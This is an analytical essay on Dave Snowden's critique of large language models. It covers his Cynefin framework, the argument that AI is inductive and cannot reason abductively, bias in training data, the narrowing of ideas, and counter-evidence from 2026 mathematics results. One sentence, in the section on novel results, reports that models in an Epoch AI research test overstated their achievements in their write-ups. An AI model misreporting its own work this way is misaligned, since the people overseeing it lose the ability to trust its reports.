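# Dave Snowden's critique of large language models and generative AI

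## Who Dave Snowden is and what he has said about AI

Dave Snowden, born in 1954, is a Welsh complexity theorist and management consultant. He is best known for Cynefin, a framework for choosing how to make decisions based on the kind of situation, and he leads research at The Cynefin Company, which he founded in 2005 as Cognitive Edge. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has been a persistent critic of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. He argues that LLMs infer from past data, that people reason differently, and that people who rely on LLMs will lose some of their own judgement. He has made most of these arguments in spoken interviews and recorded conversations, so some statements are much better documented than others.

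### From IBM to the Cynefin Company

Snowden studied physics and philosophy and worked as a strategy executive at Data Sciences, which IBM bought. In *Understanding Complexity with Dave Snowden*, an episode of the podcast OrgDev with Distinction, he recalls that his manager at IBM paid him a bonus for every vice-president who wrote to demand his dismissal. At IBM he worked on knowledge management, the study of how organisations keep and pass on what their staff know, and concluded that informal networks got more done than the formal system.

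Cynefin grew out of that work on formal and informal systems, as Snowden explained in April 2023 on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 184 Dave Snowden on Managing Complexity in Times of Crisis*. Kurtz and Snowden (2003) described the framework in *The new dynamics of strategy*, published in the IBM Systems Journal. They begin by doubting that human affairs always have an underlying order of cause and effect for a decision-maker to find. A cover article in the Harvard Business Review later made the framework famous.

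He left IBM after the Singapore government hired him to build a system for assessing risks and looking for new ones. He said on the podcast *What Can We Do In These Powerful Times?* that the contract also paid for software development at his new company. The company's main product, SenseMaker, collects many short stories, which the tellers interpret themselves.

Snowden also led the writing of *Managing complexity (and chaos) in times of crisis*, a field guide for officials and executives. According to the show notes of the podcast Accidental Gods, his Cynefin Centre produced it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The two bodies were planning a different project when COVID-19 arrived, and they moved the funding to the guide. Snowden did more than a hundred interviews for it. The senior executives he interviewed said they had relied on people they already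 trusted during the crisis, so the guide advises leaders to build informal networks across departments before they need them. It also advises them to stabilise a crisis first and leave solving it to others. On The Jim Rutt Show, Snowden gave the example of New Zealand's early lockdown, which he believes left that country with more options than Britain or Sweden had.

### Why he thinks nobody can model a complex system

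Cynefin (a Welsh word, pronounced roughly "kuh-NEV-in") sorts situations into five domains. In a clear situation, everyone can see what causes what, and a checklist is enough. In a complicated one, the links between cause and effect are still fixed, but it takes an expert to find them. A car that will not start is complicated because a mechanic can take the engine apart, put it back together and have it run as before. A complex situation has no such fixed links. When a family is working out how to care for an ageing parent, people react to one another and to each proposal, so it makes sense to try an arrangement for a few weeks, see how everyone responds, and adjust. In a chaotic situation, such as a kitchen fire, people act first and study the situation later. People are in the confused domain, which Snowden also calls aporetic, when they do not yet know what sort of problem they have.

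Most of his advice concerns the complex domain, where he makes the strong claim that one can probe a complex system but not model it. On OrgDev with Distinction he supports this with a puzzle about dots. Four dots allow six connecting lines, each of which may be present or absent, so there are 2^6, or 64, possible patterns. For n dots the number is 2^(n(n−1)/2), which is about 35 trillion for ten dots and 74 quintillion for twelve. (The totals Snowden quotes for larger sets, 3.4 trillion and 4.8 quadrillion, fit no number of dots, though the growth is as steep as he says.) After a disaster, an inquiry can pick out the one pattern that mattered and ask why nobody joined the dots, but beforehand that pattern was one among trillions.

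Snowden's stronger argument is that the rules of human affairs change. Programs play the board game go better than people do, even though it has more positions than any computer could list, because its rules are fixed. In human affairs, people notice what others are doing and change their own behavior, so whatever a model captured last month may no longer hold. He therefore recommends small "safe-to-fail" probes. Managers check each proposal for coherence, a lower bar than being right, and give every coherent one perhaps three months and $10,000. He would also count it as a failure by the manager if fewer than 40% of the probes fail.

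On The Jim Rutt Show, host Jim Rutt, a former technology executive with a long interest in complexity science, resisted Snowden's claim that a complex system has dispositions but no causality in any meaningful sense. Rutt offered the milder claim that cause and effect may exist but be impossible to trace in practice. When he later pointed out that programmers can build simulated agents with something like changing attitudes, Snowden seized on the words "something like" and answered that his own company uses the actual people. Rutt's claim about causality is easier to defend. Weather services model a chaotic system every day, and their forecasts are good for some days ahead but poor for a month ahead. Snowden's practical advice requires only this milder claim, since a manager who cannot trace causes in time has the same reason to run probes as one whose system has none.

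His attitude to AI follows largely from this. If a complex situation never repeats itself except by accident, records of earlier situations are a weak guide to it, whether a consultant or a computer reads them.

### How a language model learns

An LLM starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. If the network assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An optimisation procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

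At the end of this stage the program can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions, so developers train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated attempts more likely in future. The scorer may be another model that has learned what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs. This stage makes it harder to describe an LLM as a digest of old text, because the model learns from its own new attempts and their scores.

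Snowden describes what such a program does as induction. He relies on an old distinction between kinds of reasoning, which his blog illustrates with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that every bean in the bag is white can deduce that a bean drawn from it will be white, and that conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Someone who knows nothing about the bag but draws twenty white beans might conclude that the rest are white too. This is induction, a generalisation from observed cases, and one black bean would overturn it. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, and Snowden reserves this kind of reasoning for people.

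Snowden's distrust of induction is older than his interest in LLMs. He has long attacked management research for interviewing ten or fifteen successful companies and turning what they share into a recipe. On OrgDev with Distinction, he mocked the habit by noting that a country's consumption of dark chocolate correlates with its Nobel prizes. He now makes much the same complaint about AI, which draws on far more cases. Many people disagree with him about the value of so much data. Felin and Holweg (2024) quote the management writers Davenport and Kirby, who held in 2016 that algorithms already drew better insights from data than most humans and that the gap would only widen.

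### What he has said, and when

Snowden was talking about algorithms well before there were chatbots built on large language models. In his TEDx talk in Nicosia, *Complexity, citizen engagement in a post-social media time* (Snowden, 2017), he proposed networks of human agents as a better way to handle uncertainty. The talk's summary opens with the line "Anything an algorithm can interpret an algorithm can create". In an early appearance on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 11*), he worried that people who know a little chaos theory are tempted to believe they can rely on agent-based models, simulation or AI.

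Snowden's fullest early statement on AI is a blog post of 13 August 2019, Cognitive Edge's *Swarm ‘intelligence’ 2 of 2* (2019). He ranks AI with nuclear war, biological engineering and global warming as an existential threat, but insists that he is no Luddite and that digital tools do real good in navigation and medical diagnosis. He worries that AI sorts people into clusters of shared prejudice for the benefit of politicians and marketers, that biased training data produce biased decisions (he cites software for screening job applicants), and that people are making themselves more like machines. He writes that we are "planning to meet them half way" by letting procedures, spreadsheets and devices replace judgement. The post is a firm source because it is dated and he wrote it himself, though he warns readers that these points began as rhetorical devices, adding that he stands by them. The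 AI he had in mind was trading algorithms, recruitment filters and targeted messaging, so the post shows where his critique came from but not what he thinks of LLMs.

Snowden discussed LLMs in the Jim Rutt episode of 18 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, though most of the hour and a half concerns the field guide. When Rutt raised the subject, Snowden said his company was breaking its working methods into small components, and that a system that could hold all of them in memory might assemble them in ways no person could. But he had also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, citing malware and developers with no grounding in ethics. The Jim Rutt Show labels its transcript rough and unrevised, so it is more reliable for the gist of his answers than for his exact words.

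Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), an interview with Ross Dawson dated 20 December, contains nearly all of Snowden's later critique. He goes through the kinds of logic, says that AI cannot think abductively, calls for carefully built training data, and names dependence as the main danger, noting that he can smell snow coming but his children can't. He also complains that the people who wanted some control over AI had lost out in "the recent debacle", most likely the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive the month before. The published transcript is long and follows his argument well, but it garbles technical terms, printing "high obstruction metadata" where he plainly said "abstraction".

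The best source for Snowden's argument about abduction is a post he wrote for The Cynefin Company's blog. The post is undated, but it was online by May 2024 and may predate the Dawson interview. It is one of a pair he wrote on how people decide under uncertainty. In it he refuses to use the term "artificial intelligence", preferring to speak of algorithms. He also promises a series of posts on AI, tied to planned events and a new "sensing capability".

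HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, an undated page from a company that sells software to IT departments, needs more careful reading. It is presented as highlights of a conversation, parts of which the interviewer has interpreted, so none of the wording is certainly Snowden's. According to the page, AI is inductive, reinforces the prejudices of the past if left to trawl the web, and weakens its users' judgement. Some of the details are plainly wrong. The page gives the human brain's power use as four megawatts, when the usual estimate is about 20 watts, and calls LLMs the biggest contributor to global warming, although all data centres together use only a small share of the world's electricity. Its advice to "stimulate or simulate" a complex system is also hard to reconcile with what Snowden told Rutt about simulation. The page reports "strong evidence" that AI users lose moral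 judgement, but names no study. Snowden described the same loss to Dawson as a future danger. His view may have hardened, but an undated paraphrase is not enough to establish that.

The OrgDev with Distinction episode is undated too, but Snowden mentions a return to Ukraine in the coming January and a sudden withdrawal of American research funding, which together suggest the second half of 2025. He announces a six-month research programme in which his company would audit the decisions that organisations make, establish the balance between human and machine reasoning in each, and find out which routine inductive work people must practise for years before they can do the abductive kind. He grants that AI does some of that routine work better than people, but worries that people who never do it will not acquire the higher skill. He says again, as he did in 2019, that we are meeting the machine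 halfway. His fear has changed little since then, except that he now blames the habit of treating text as if it were all of knowledge. The transcript is machine-made and spells Cynefin "canvan", but it is long enough to make his reasoning clear.

Snowden's other spoken statements include a Voicecraft conversation of July 2025 and the podcast "Reclaiming Human Sense-Making in an Age of AI Worship". The longest is "An AI Rant", a video of two hours and twenty minutes with Simon Wardley, a former chief executive who invented a widely used method of mapping business strategy. An online group, The Lounge, hosted it and advertised it as a talk about what the two men like about AI and what annoys them. It was available by January 2026, when David Gurteen, who runs a large network of knowledge managers, recommended it in Gurteen Knowledge Letter's *Issue 307* (2026). Gurteen found real gems in it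 but admitted that it wanders. For people with less time, he suggested a shorter Snowden video whose title sums up Snowden's position: "AI Can Assist Our Thinking But It Shouldn't Replace Our Judgement".

On 5 March 2026 Bruce Temkin interviewed Snowden about leadership under uncertainty for Humanity at Scale's *Sense-Making Through Uncertainty* (2026). The programme notes list the contrast between human abductive and AI inductive thinking among the topics. In *A new definition of anthro-complexity*, posted on 13 March, Corrigan (2026), a consultant who follows Snowden's work, remarks on how much Snowden had published in the preceding weeks. His company's site, The Cynefin Company's *Making Sense of Complexity*, lists "No abduction without abstraction" among its 2026 titles.

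## The claim that language models cannot form new hypotheses

Snowden's main objection to LLMs is that they cannot form new hypotheses by abduction, which he thinks people do naturally. If he is right, an LLM will be least useful in situations nobody has seen before, which is when a manager most needs help.

### What he means by abduction

Snowden uses a bag of beans to illustrate abduction on his blog. Someone who knows that every bean in a bag is white finds some white beans and guesses that they came from the bag. The guess would explain their colour, but it could be wrong, since white beans can come from anywhere. Snowden takes the example from Erik Larson, an American computer scientist, but it comes originally from Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who introduced the term "abduction". In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Larson argues that working AI systems rely on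 deduction or induction, that neither will turn into abduction however much data people add, and that nobody has a theory of abduction good enough to turn into a program.

In an interview with Ross Dawson on Amplifying Cognition, Snowden described three accounts of abduction, which he considers compatible. For Peirce, abduction begins when an observer meets a surprising fact. The observer sees that the fact would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his daughter Nora connect abduction with metaphor, the description of one thing in terms of another. According to *Abduction*, an article on the Cynefin wiki, Gregory Bateson found abduction in dreams, parables, art, religion and the whole of science. Snowden told Dawson that he was using metaphor in this way himself, in a paper on how animals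 and indigenous people look for food when they do not know where it is.

Snowden believes that people made music and drawings before they had much language, and that the habit lasted because abstraction distracts people from the material in front of them and lets them make unexpected connections. SenseMaker applies this idea by having people interpret their own stories in abstract terms. An analyst then looks for stories with similar interpretations but different contents. The wiki's example is a set of unrelated workplace practices that are all associated with psychological safety, meaning that staff feel able to speak up.

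The bean example is much easier than any of this, because the observer already knows about the bag and only has to choose an explanation. Computers have been able to do that for decades. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Bayesian network, which maps causes and effects and their probabilities, can work out the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. Thinking of an explanation that nobody has considered is harder, and Peirce's scheme does not describe how people do it, since the hypothesis simply appears in the second step. Snowden's claim about machines is plainly false unless it is about this harder ability.

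### How firmly he makes the argument

His remarks on the subject amount to an argument with three premises:

1. AI reasons inductively, from its training data.
2. People reason abductively and do not need training data.
3. Dealing with novelty requires abduction.

It follows that AI cannot deal with novelty.

Snowden is more careful in writing than in speech. In a post for The Cynefin Company, he writes that abduction "appears to be" uniquely human, that algorithms have not managed it "today", and that, as Larson argues, it may be impossible for them. The post is almost certainly the one that the wiki lists as *Patterns & pragmatism 2 of 3* and dates to 13 January 2024, about three weeks after he told Dawson that the programs "can't think abductively". His later statements also drop the hedges. HappySignals quotes him as saying that AI is "not going to see novelty", and *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden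 Keynote* (Snowden, 2026), the slides for a talk in January 2026, includes the line "Abduction is how humans reason; computers are inductive". Most of his audiences hear the unhedged version, which doesn't allow for a machine that might one day prove him wrong.

His choice of words is part of his argument. He prefers "algorithmic" or "artificial inference" to "artificial intelligence", because he thinks the usual name implies that a program has understanding it lacks. He told Dawson that he would worry less if the machines were going to be intelligent, and that they are only "a super-fast set of algorithms". In the week after the January post he published two more posts, *Algorithmic Induction* and *Anthropomorphising idiot savants*. "Artificial inference" is a reasonable name, but it does not help his case much, since abduction is also a form of inference.

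### Whether LLMs can only do induction

LLMs learn inductively in the sense that developers train them on past examples. But training only determines a network's settings, and what the network can do with those settings on a new problem is a separate question. Natural selection also kept whatever had worked in earlier environments, and Snowden believes it gave people abduction. He would need a further reason to think that training could never do the same for a machine.

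He also uses the word "induction" very broadly. In The Cynefin Company's *A brief conversation with Gary Klein*, Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, suggests that conducting experiments might be a fourth kind of reasoning. Snowden replies that an experiment normally tests a hypothesis, so it is induction, whereas "shaking the tree" to see what happens is abductive. This is close to Peirce, who used abduction for proposing hypotheses and induction for testing them. Floridi and colleagues make the same distinction, but their view of where LLMs are weak is almost exactly the opposite of Snowden's. They think an LLM easily produces candidate explanations but fails to check them against the world.

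Floridi and colleagues still agree with Snowden that an LLM does not reason abductively. They describe it as having a "stochastic" core, meaning that it works by probabilities, and an abductive appearance. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, an LLM may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and settle on the battery. A mechanic might well say the same, but according to Floridi and colleagues, the LLM is producing a probable explanation from the many written explanations of car trouble it has absorbed. They grant that an LLM seems to manage weak abduction, which is coming up with a plausible story, and can often pick the best explanation from options it is given. They also observe that it tends to guess when a sensible person would ask for more information, which they call over-abduction.

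The paper bases its argument on how LLMs work and on other people's tests, and the argument has trouble accounting for recent models. It attributes the progress of the GPT series to scale and broader training data, which leaves out what models learn from their own attempts in reinforcement learning. When an LLM beats people at a reasoning task, the paper replies that the model may have met many similar examples in training. That cannot explain the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, though it is a fair suspicion about an exam question. Floridi and colleagues limit their claim to text-only models that work by completing tokens, and they stay agnostic about later systems. They also concede that a machine's hypothesis may be identical to a person's, though produced by a different process. For someone who wants a hypothesis to test, that concession matters more than the disagreement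 about what to call the process.

### Whether people do without training data

Snowden told Dawson that people do not need training datasets because they do not forecast from past events. Someone on the savannah who sees a large yellow animal with sharp teeth running at them does not look it up in a catalogue of African wildlife before reacting.

His blog post suggests that human intuition also depends on past experience. In it he approvingly quotes Larry Prusak, a writer on knowledge management, who called intuition "compressed experience". One of his examples is the London taxi driver, who spends more than two years riding round the city on a scooter to learn its streets, and whose hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in navigation) grows as a result. Another is the retired engineer who fixes a machine with one tap and bills £20 for the hammer blow and £2,980 for knowing where to hit.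 Both have had a great deal of training data, which came through their bodies and their work instead of through text. They could not write most of it down, but they would be poor at their jobs without it. Snowden also recommends the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that the brain is constantly predicting what its senses will report. Under Clark's theory, people also predict from experience, so if doing that makes a machine inductive, people are inductive too.

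The more modest claim that people need far fewer examples than LLMs is easier to defend. After listening to one of Snowden's podcasts, the business writer Neil Perkin wrote in Only Dead Fish's *The differences between how LLMs and humans learn* that people can learn a concept from one or a few examples, while LLMs typically need massive datasets. (Perkin mixes Snowden's points with his own, so Snowden might not put it this way.) The contrast is real if the examples used in training are counted. It is much smaller after training, since a trained LLM can often pick up a new pattern from two or three examples in a prompt, and an adult who learns from a single example draws on years of experience.

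Snowden concedes, both to Dawson and on his blog, that abduction makes people prone to conspiracy theories. This concedes more than he seems to think, because he defines abduction as finding the shortest connection between things that seem unconnected, and a conspiracy theorist does exactly that. He told Dawson that the "problem of abduction" is deciding whose hunch is right when several people have different ones, and he would address it by asking a whole workforce to interpret the same idea. So human hunches need checking by someone other than the person who had them. An LLM's confident inventions also need outside checking, and it is hard to see why a person's unreliable guess should count as insight and an LLM's as a mere product of statistics.

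### What he says about energy

Snowden also compares how much energy the two kinds of reasoning need. He told Dawson that people evolved to make decisions using little energy, and that they scan less than 5% of the available data before deciding. The general point is sound, but his figures are not. HappySignals reports him as saying that the brain uses four megawatts, which is 200,000 times too high. That would be enough electricity for several thousand homes, whereas the brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day. The figure must be a slip by him or the interviewer, because it undermines his argument.

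On the same page, Snowden calls LLMs the biggest contributor to global warming at the moment. The International Energy Agency, in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel, and LLMs accounted for only part of that. Data centres have grown quickly since then, but coal-fired power stations emit dozens of times as much.

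With Dawson he used another comparison, saying that producing a training dataset has the carbon footprint of a transatlantic flight. He was probably remembering *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of LLMs that he mentions in the same interview. It likened the energy for training one early language model to a flight across America. That model was tiny by present standards, and training a leading LLM now takes far more energy, so here his comparison understates the footprint.

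### Whether machines have produced anything new

Felin and Holweg make a more scholarly case for Snowden's third premise, using the example of heavier-than-air flight. Before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, the record consisted mostly of failures, and a system that extrapolated from it would have predicted another failure. The brothers had a theory of how flight could work, and they used it to choose experiments that produced new data. Felin and Holweg call this gap between what people believe and what the existing data support a "data-belief asymmetry", and they regard it as a source of novelty that AI lacks.

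A result from July 2026 is hard to fit into that picture. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by means of polynomials. If such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, the conjecture says, then it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and it has an inverse that is also polynomial. The technical condition is that the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is a constant other than zero. As Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains, the AI model Fable helped to show that this is false in three dimensions. The counterexample is the map

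F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the condition. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this quickly, but finding the example was harder. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A geometric explanation of why the example works came afterwards. The two-dimensional case is still open.

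A defender of Snowden could call this a clever search for an object that people had already described, but most of the recent results are of a different kind. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%, and the rest are mostly general proofs. It estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far too little for trying everything. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to find new uses for them. In early December djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.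 On 20 November, for instance, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known problem in mathematics, while working with the company's internal Claude models.

A finished proof is deductive, but finding one usually means guessing which intermediate statements might be true and would be useful if they were. If those guesses count as abduction, AI is not merely inductive. If they do not, a machine can produce something new without abduction. The unqualified version of Snowden's argument fails in both cases because one of its premises is false.

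Evidence from outside mathematics supports Snowden better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the models' write-ups overstated what they had done. This looks like the failure Snowden would predict, though it is a single test, and Epoch AI chose the human method because it had worked. Most human researchers, given the same task and budget, would probably not have found it either.

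Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The case fits Peirce's definition well. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's theory made that surprising fact a matter of course. A model that derived general relativity could not have copied the answer, and it would have produced a new theory of the physical world rather than just solved a problem that someone had set. Failure would be harder to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern LLM learns from, and almost all physicists of the time also failed to derive the theory.

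### Problems without checkable answers

Snowden's best reply is that answers in organisational life can't be checked the way they can in mathematics. Open problems in mathematics are already stated precisely, their rules stay fixed, and a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on similar problems and learn from its scores. When a company's best staff are leaving, somebody has to notice that something odd is happening, and the explanation they act on changes how everyone else behaves, so nobody can try another one under the same conditions. In his post, Snowden stresses this noticing and warns that methods for reducing uncertainty can hide an anomaly until it is too late to act.

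His company has moved towards this position. *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, a March 2026 newsletter from The Cynefin Company, proposes deciding what machines should do according to the kind of situation, and sets aside the debate about their capability. There is some evidence that ordinary work remains difficult for language models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. That does not show that the models lacked hypotheses, since a model can also fail because it does not know how an organisation likes things done. The training-technique test also complicates the reply, because the models did badly even though they could measure their results, so slow and expensive feedback may be as much of an obstacle as no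 feedback.

The reply also applies to people, since a manager with a hunch about why staff are leaving cannot check it in advance either. Snowden therefore recommends running small, cheap probes on every coherent idea, and this method does not depend on who or what thought of the idea. Floridi and colleagues similarly recommend that an LLM suggest explanations for an anomaly and that people test them. They cite Remo Pareschi's study of criminal investigation, in which GPT-based assistants proposed several accounts of how a crime might have happened. The investigators thought some of these were new and worth following up, even if they turned out to be wrong.

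## Dependence on training data and the past

Snowden explicitly argues that models trained on the web repeat the prejudices of the past and fail to detect what is new. He also hints that they narrow the range of interpretations people consider. He tends to treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. A model could be free of prejudice and still miss a new development, and a model that is poor at detecting novelty could still offer users more interpretations of a situation than they would have thought of alone.

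### Prejudice

Snowden was concerned about training data before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021, he shared a conference session with Phaedra Boinodiris, who worked on trustworthy AI at IBM. According to the session description in Above and Beyond KM's *AI Practice and Ethics for KM* (2021), they were to cover the creation of training datasets "in light of the recent Google controversies".

The main controversy was over *Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper Snowden later mentioned to Ross Dawson when explaining why training data should be balanced. Its lead authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on AI ethics. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020 (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned), and the paper came out the following March. Snowden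 said a Google employee wrote it and an ex-Google employee published it, which is right about Gebru but leaves out the university authors.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Its argument about training data is more relevant to Snowden's critique than the famous phrase in its title. A larger dataset is not necessarily more varied. GPT-2's developers, for example, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can reduce variety further. One large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, many of them sexual, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives.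 The paper adds that a model keeps using the language of its training period after a social movement has changed how people talk. Dependence on past data can therefore cause both prejudice and blindness to novelty.

Cleaning the training data also doesn't help people who wrote little of it. *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, an essay on oral and local traditions, points out that Hindi and Swahili count as "low-resource" languages in computing, though each has a vast number of speakers.

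Models have changed a good deal since 2021 because developers now train them further on human ratings. In a 2024 Nature paper, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether this removes racial prejudice. They gave several models statements in African American English or standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. When the models had to sentence an imaginary murderer based on one such statement, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Training on human ratings had taught models to speak well of Black people when asked directly, but the prejudice against the dialect remained.

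A 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a bias in the opposite direction. When they asked models to choose whom to interview for a job and added realistic details about the employer to the prompt, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. A model that only repeated past hiring decisions would not do that. Snowden is right to expect bias, but employers have to test for it because it may not match the old prejudice.

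### Novelty

A model can miss something new because it happened after training ended. Neil Perkin, the business writer who took up Snowden's argument in Only Dead Fish, describes LLMs as "frozen at their training cutoff". The usual fix is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program splits a collection of documents into passages, finds the ones most similar to the user's question, and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from material it never trained on. Many chatbots now search the web in a similar way.

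Snowden told Dawson on Amplifying Cognition that "Rag isn't enough" but gave no reason before moving on to training datasets. One possible reason is that retrieval finds passages that resemble the question. A manager who asks why sales fell will get documents about sales but may miss the delivery driver's odd remark that explains the fall. Training also still affects how the model interprets the retrieved passages. But retrieval is enough for many questions, such as what a new regulation requires, where the user mostly needs the text of the regulation.

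*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article for a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, gives a more technical account of why models might overlook the unusual. It argues that models favour whatever appeared often in training, and that the way software picks each token strengthens this preference. One common method, top-p sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three and cannot choose the fourth. The article concludes that rare formulations become practically inaccessible, and that scientific and strategic breakthroughs are therefore out of reach for now.

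That doesn't follow, because a new idea seldom needs improbable words. A model that has only two acceptable tokens at each of 200 steps can write 2^200 different texts, or about 10^60, and almost none of them has been written yet. The probabilities also depend on the prompt and the model's own working, so a step that is rare on the web can become likely after a page of reasoning. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that breakthroughs were possible, at least in mathematics.

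Even so, LLMs do favour the familiar. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues, whose work the article cites, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. When they tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, it did much better, but likely messages were still easier for it. An LLM that summarises staff reports could similarly replace a strange remark with the ordinary one it most resembles.

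Snowden often says that people do this too. Cognitive Edge's *Weak signal detection* (2020), a paper from his company, warns that people easily miss novelty and that success makes them worse at noticing it. His favourite evidence, which also appears in slides he used in January 2026, is an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Long training had made them good at finding nodules but had also led them to miss the gorilla, and Snowden says something very similar about AI.

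### Narrowing

In a post for The Cynefin Company on how people decide under uncertainty, Snowden compares two pictures, and this is the closest he comes to saying that AI narrows interpretation. One is a photograph of a misty scene, and the other is an image he got by asking DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for "a panorama of humans managing complex patterns in nature". He finds the photograph full of possibilities and ambiguities, though someone experienced with boats would know at once what could be done and why there was mist. The DALL-E picture is highly structured, with forest all around and a straight path that he thinks might distract people from exciting side trips.

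The comparison shows what Snowden means by lost ambiguity, since the photograph gives an experienced viewer something to work out and the DALL-E image does not. But it is poor evidence about image generators. Snowden chose the photograph, presumably because he liked its mood, whereas he told DALL-E to show people managing patterns and didn't ask for mist.

Perkin, one of Snowden's readers, makes the general claim that LLMs "trend towards the average and most probable" by design, but he does not attribute the idea to Snowden. Snowden did advise Dawson's listeners to read broadly and not let others limit their sources of information, but he was talking about reading in general. He would probably agree with Perkin, though he did not make the claim himself.

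Homogenisation is nevertheless the claim with the best experimental support. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 of these questions from every model they compared. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. kelaenderkoe's *Why AI Writing Converges* reproduces the paper's best-known plot, which shows answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time". The answers form tight clusters, with time as a river in one and as a weaver in another. A team that consults several models to get independent opinions may therefore get much the same opinion several times.

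Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar effect on people in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, which reanalysed earlier experiments. In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from the people working without ChatGPT was unique, compared with 6% of the ideas from those who used it. Nine of the ChatGPT users, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

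But AI does not always narrow what people think of. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants first saw example ideas, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than groups that saw none, but the individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas made no difference. The results probably differ from those of the toy experiment because these participants reacted to a ready-made set of examples instead of each asking a chatbot for an answer.

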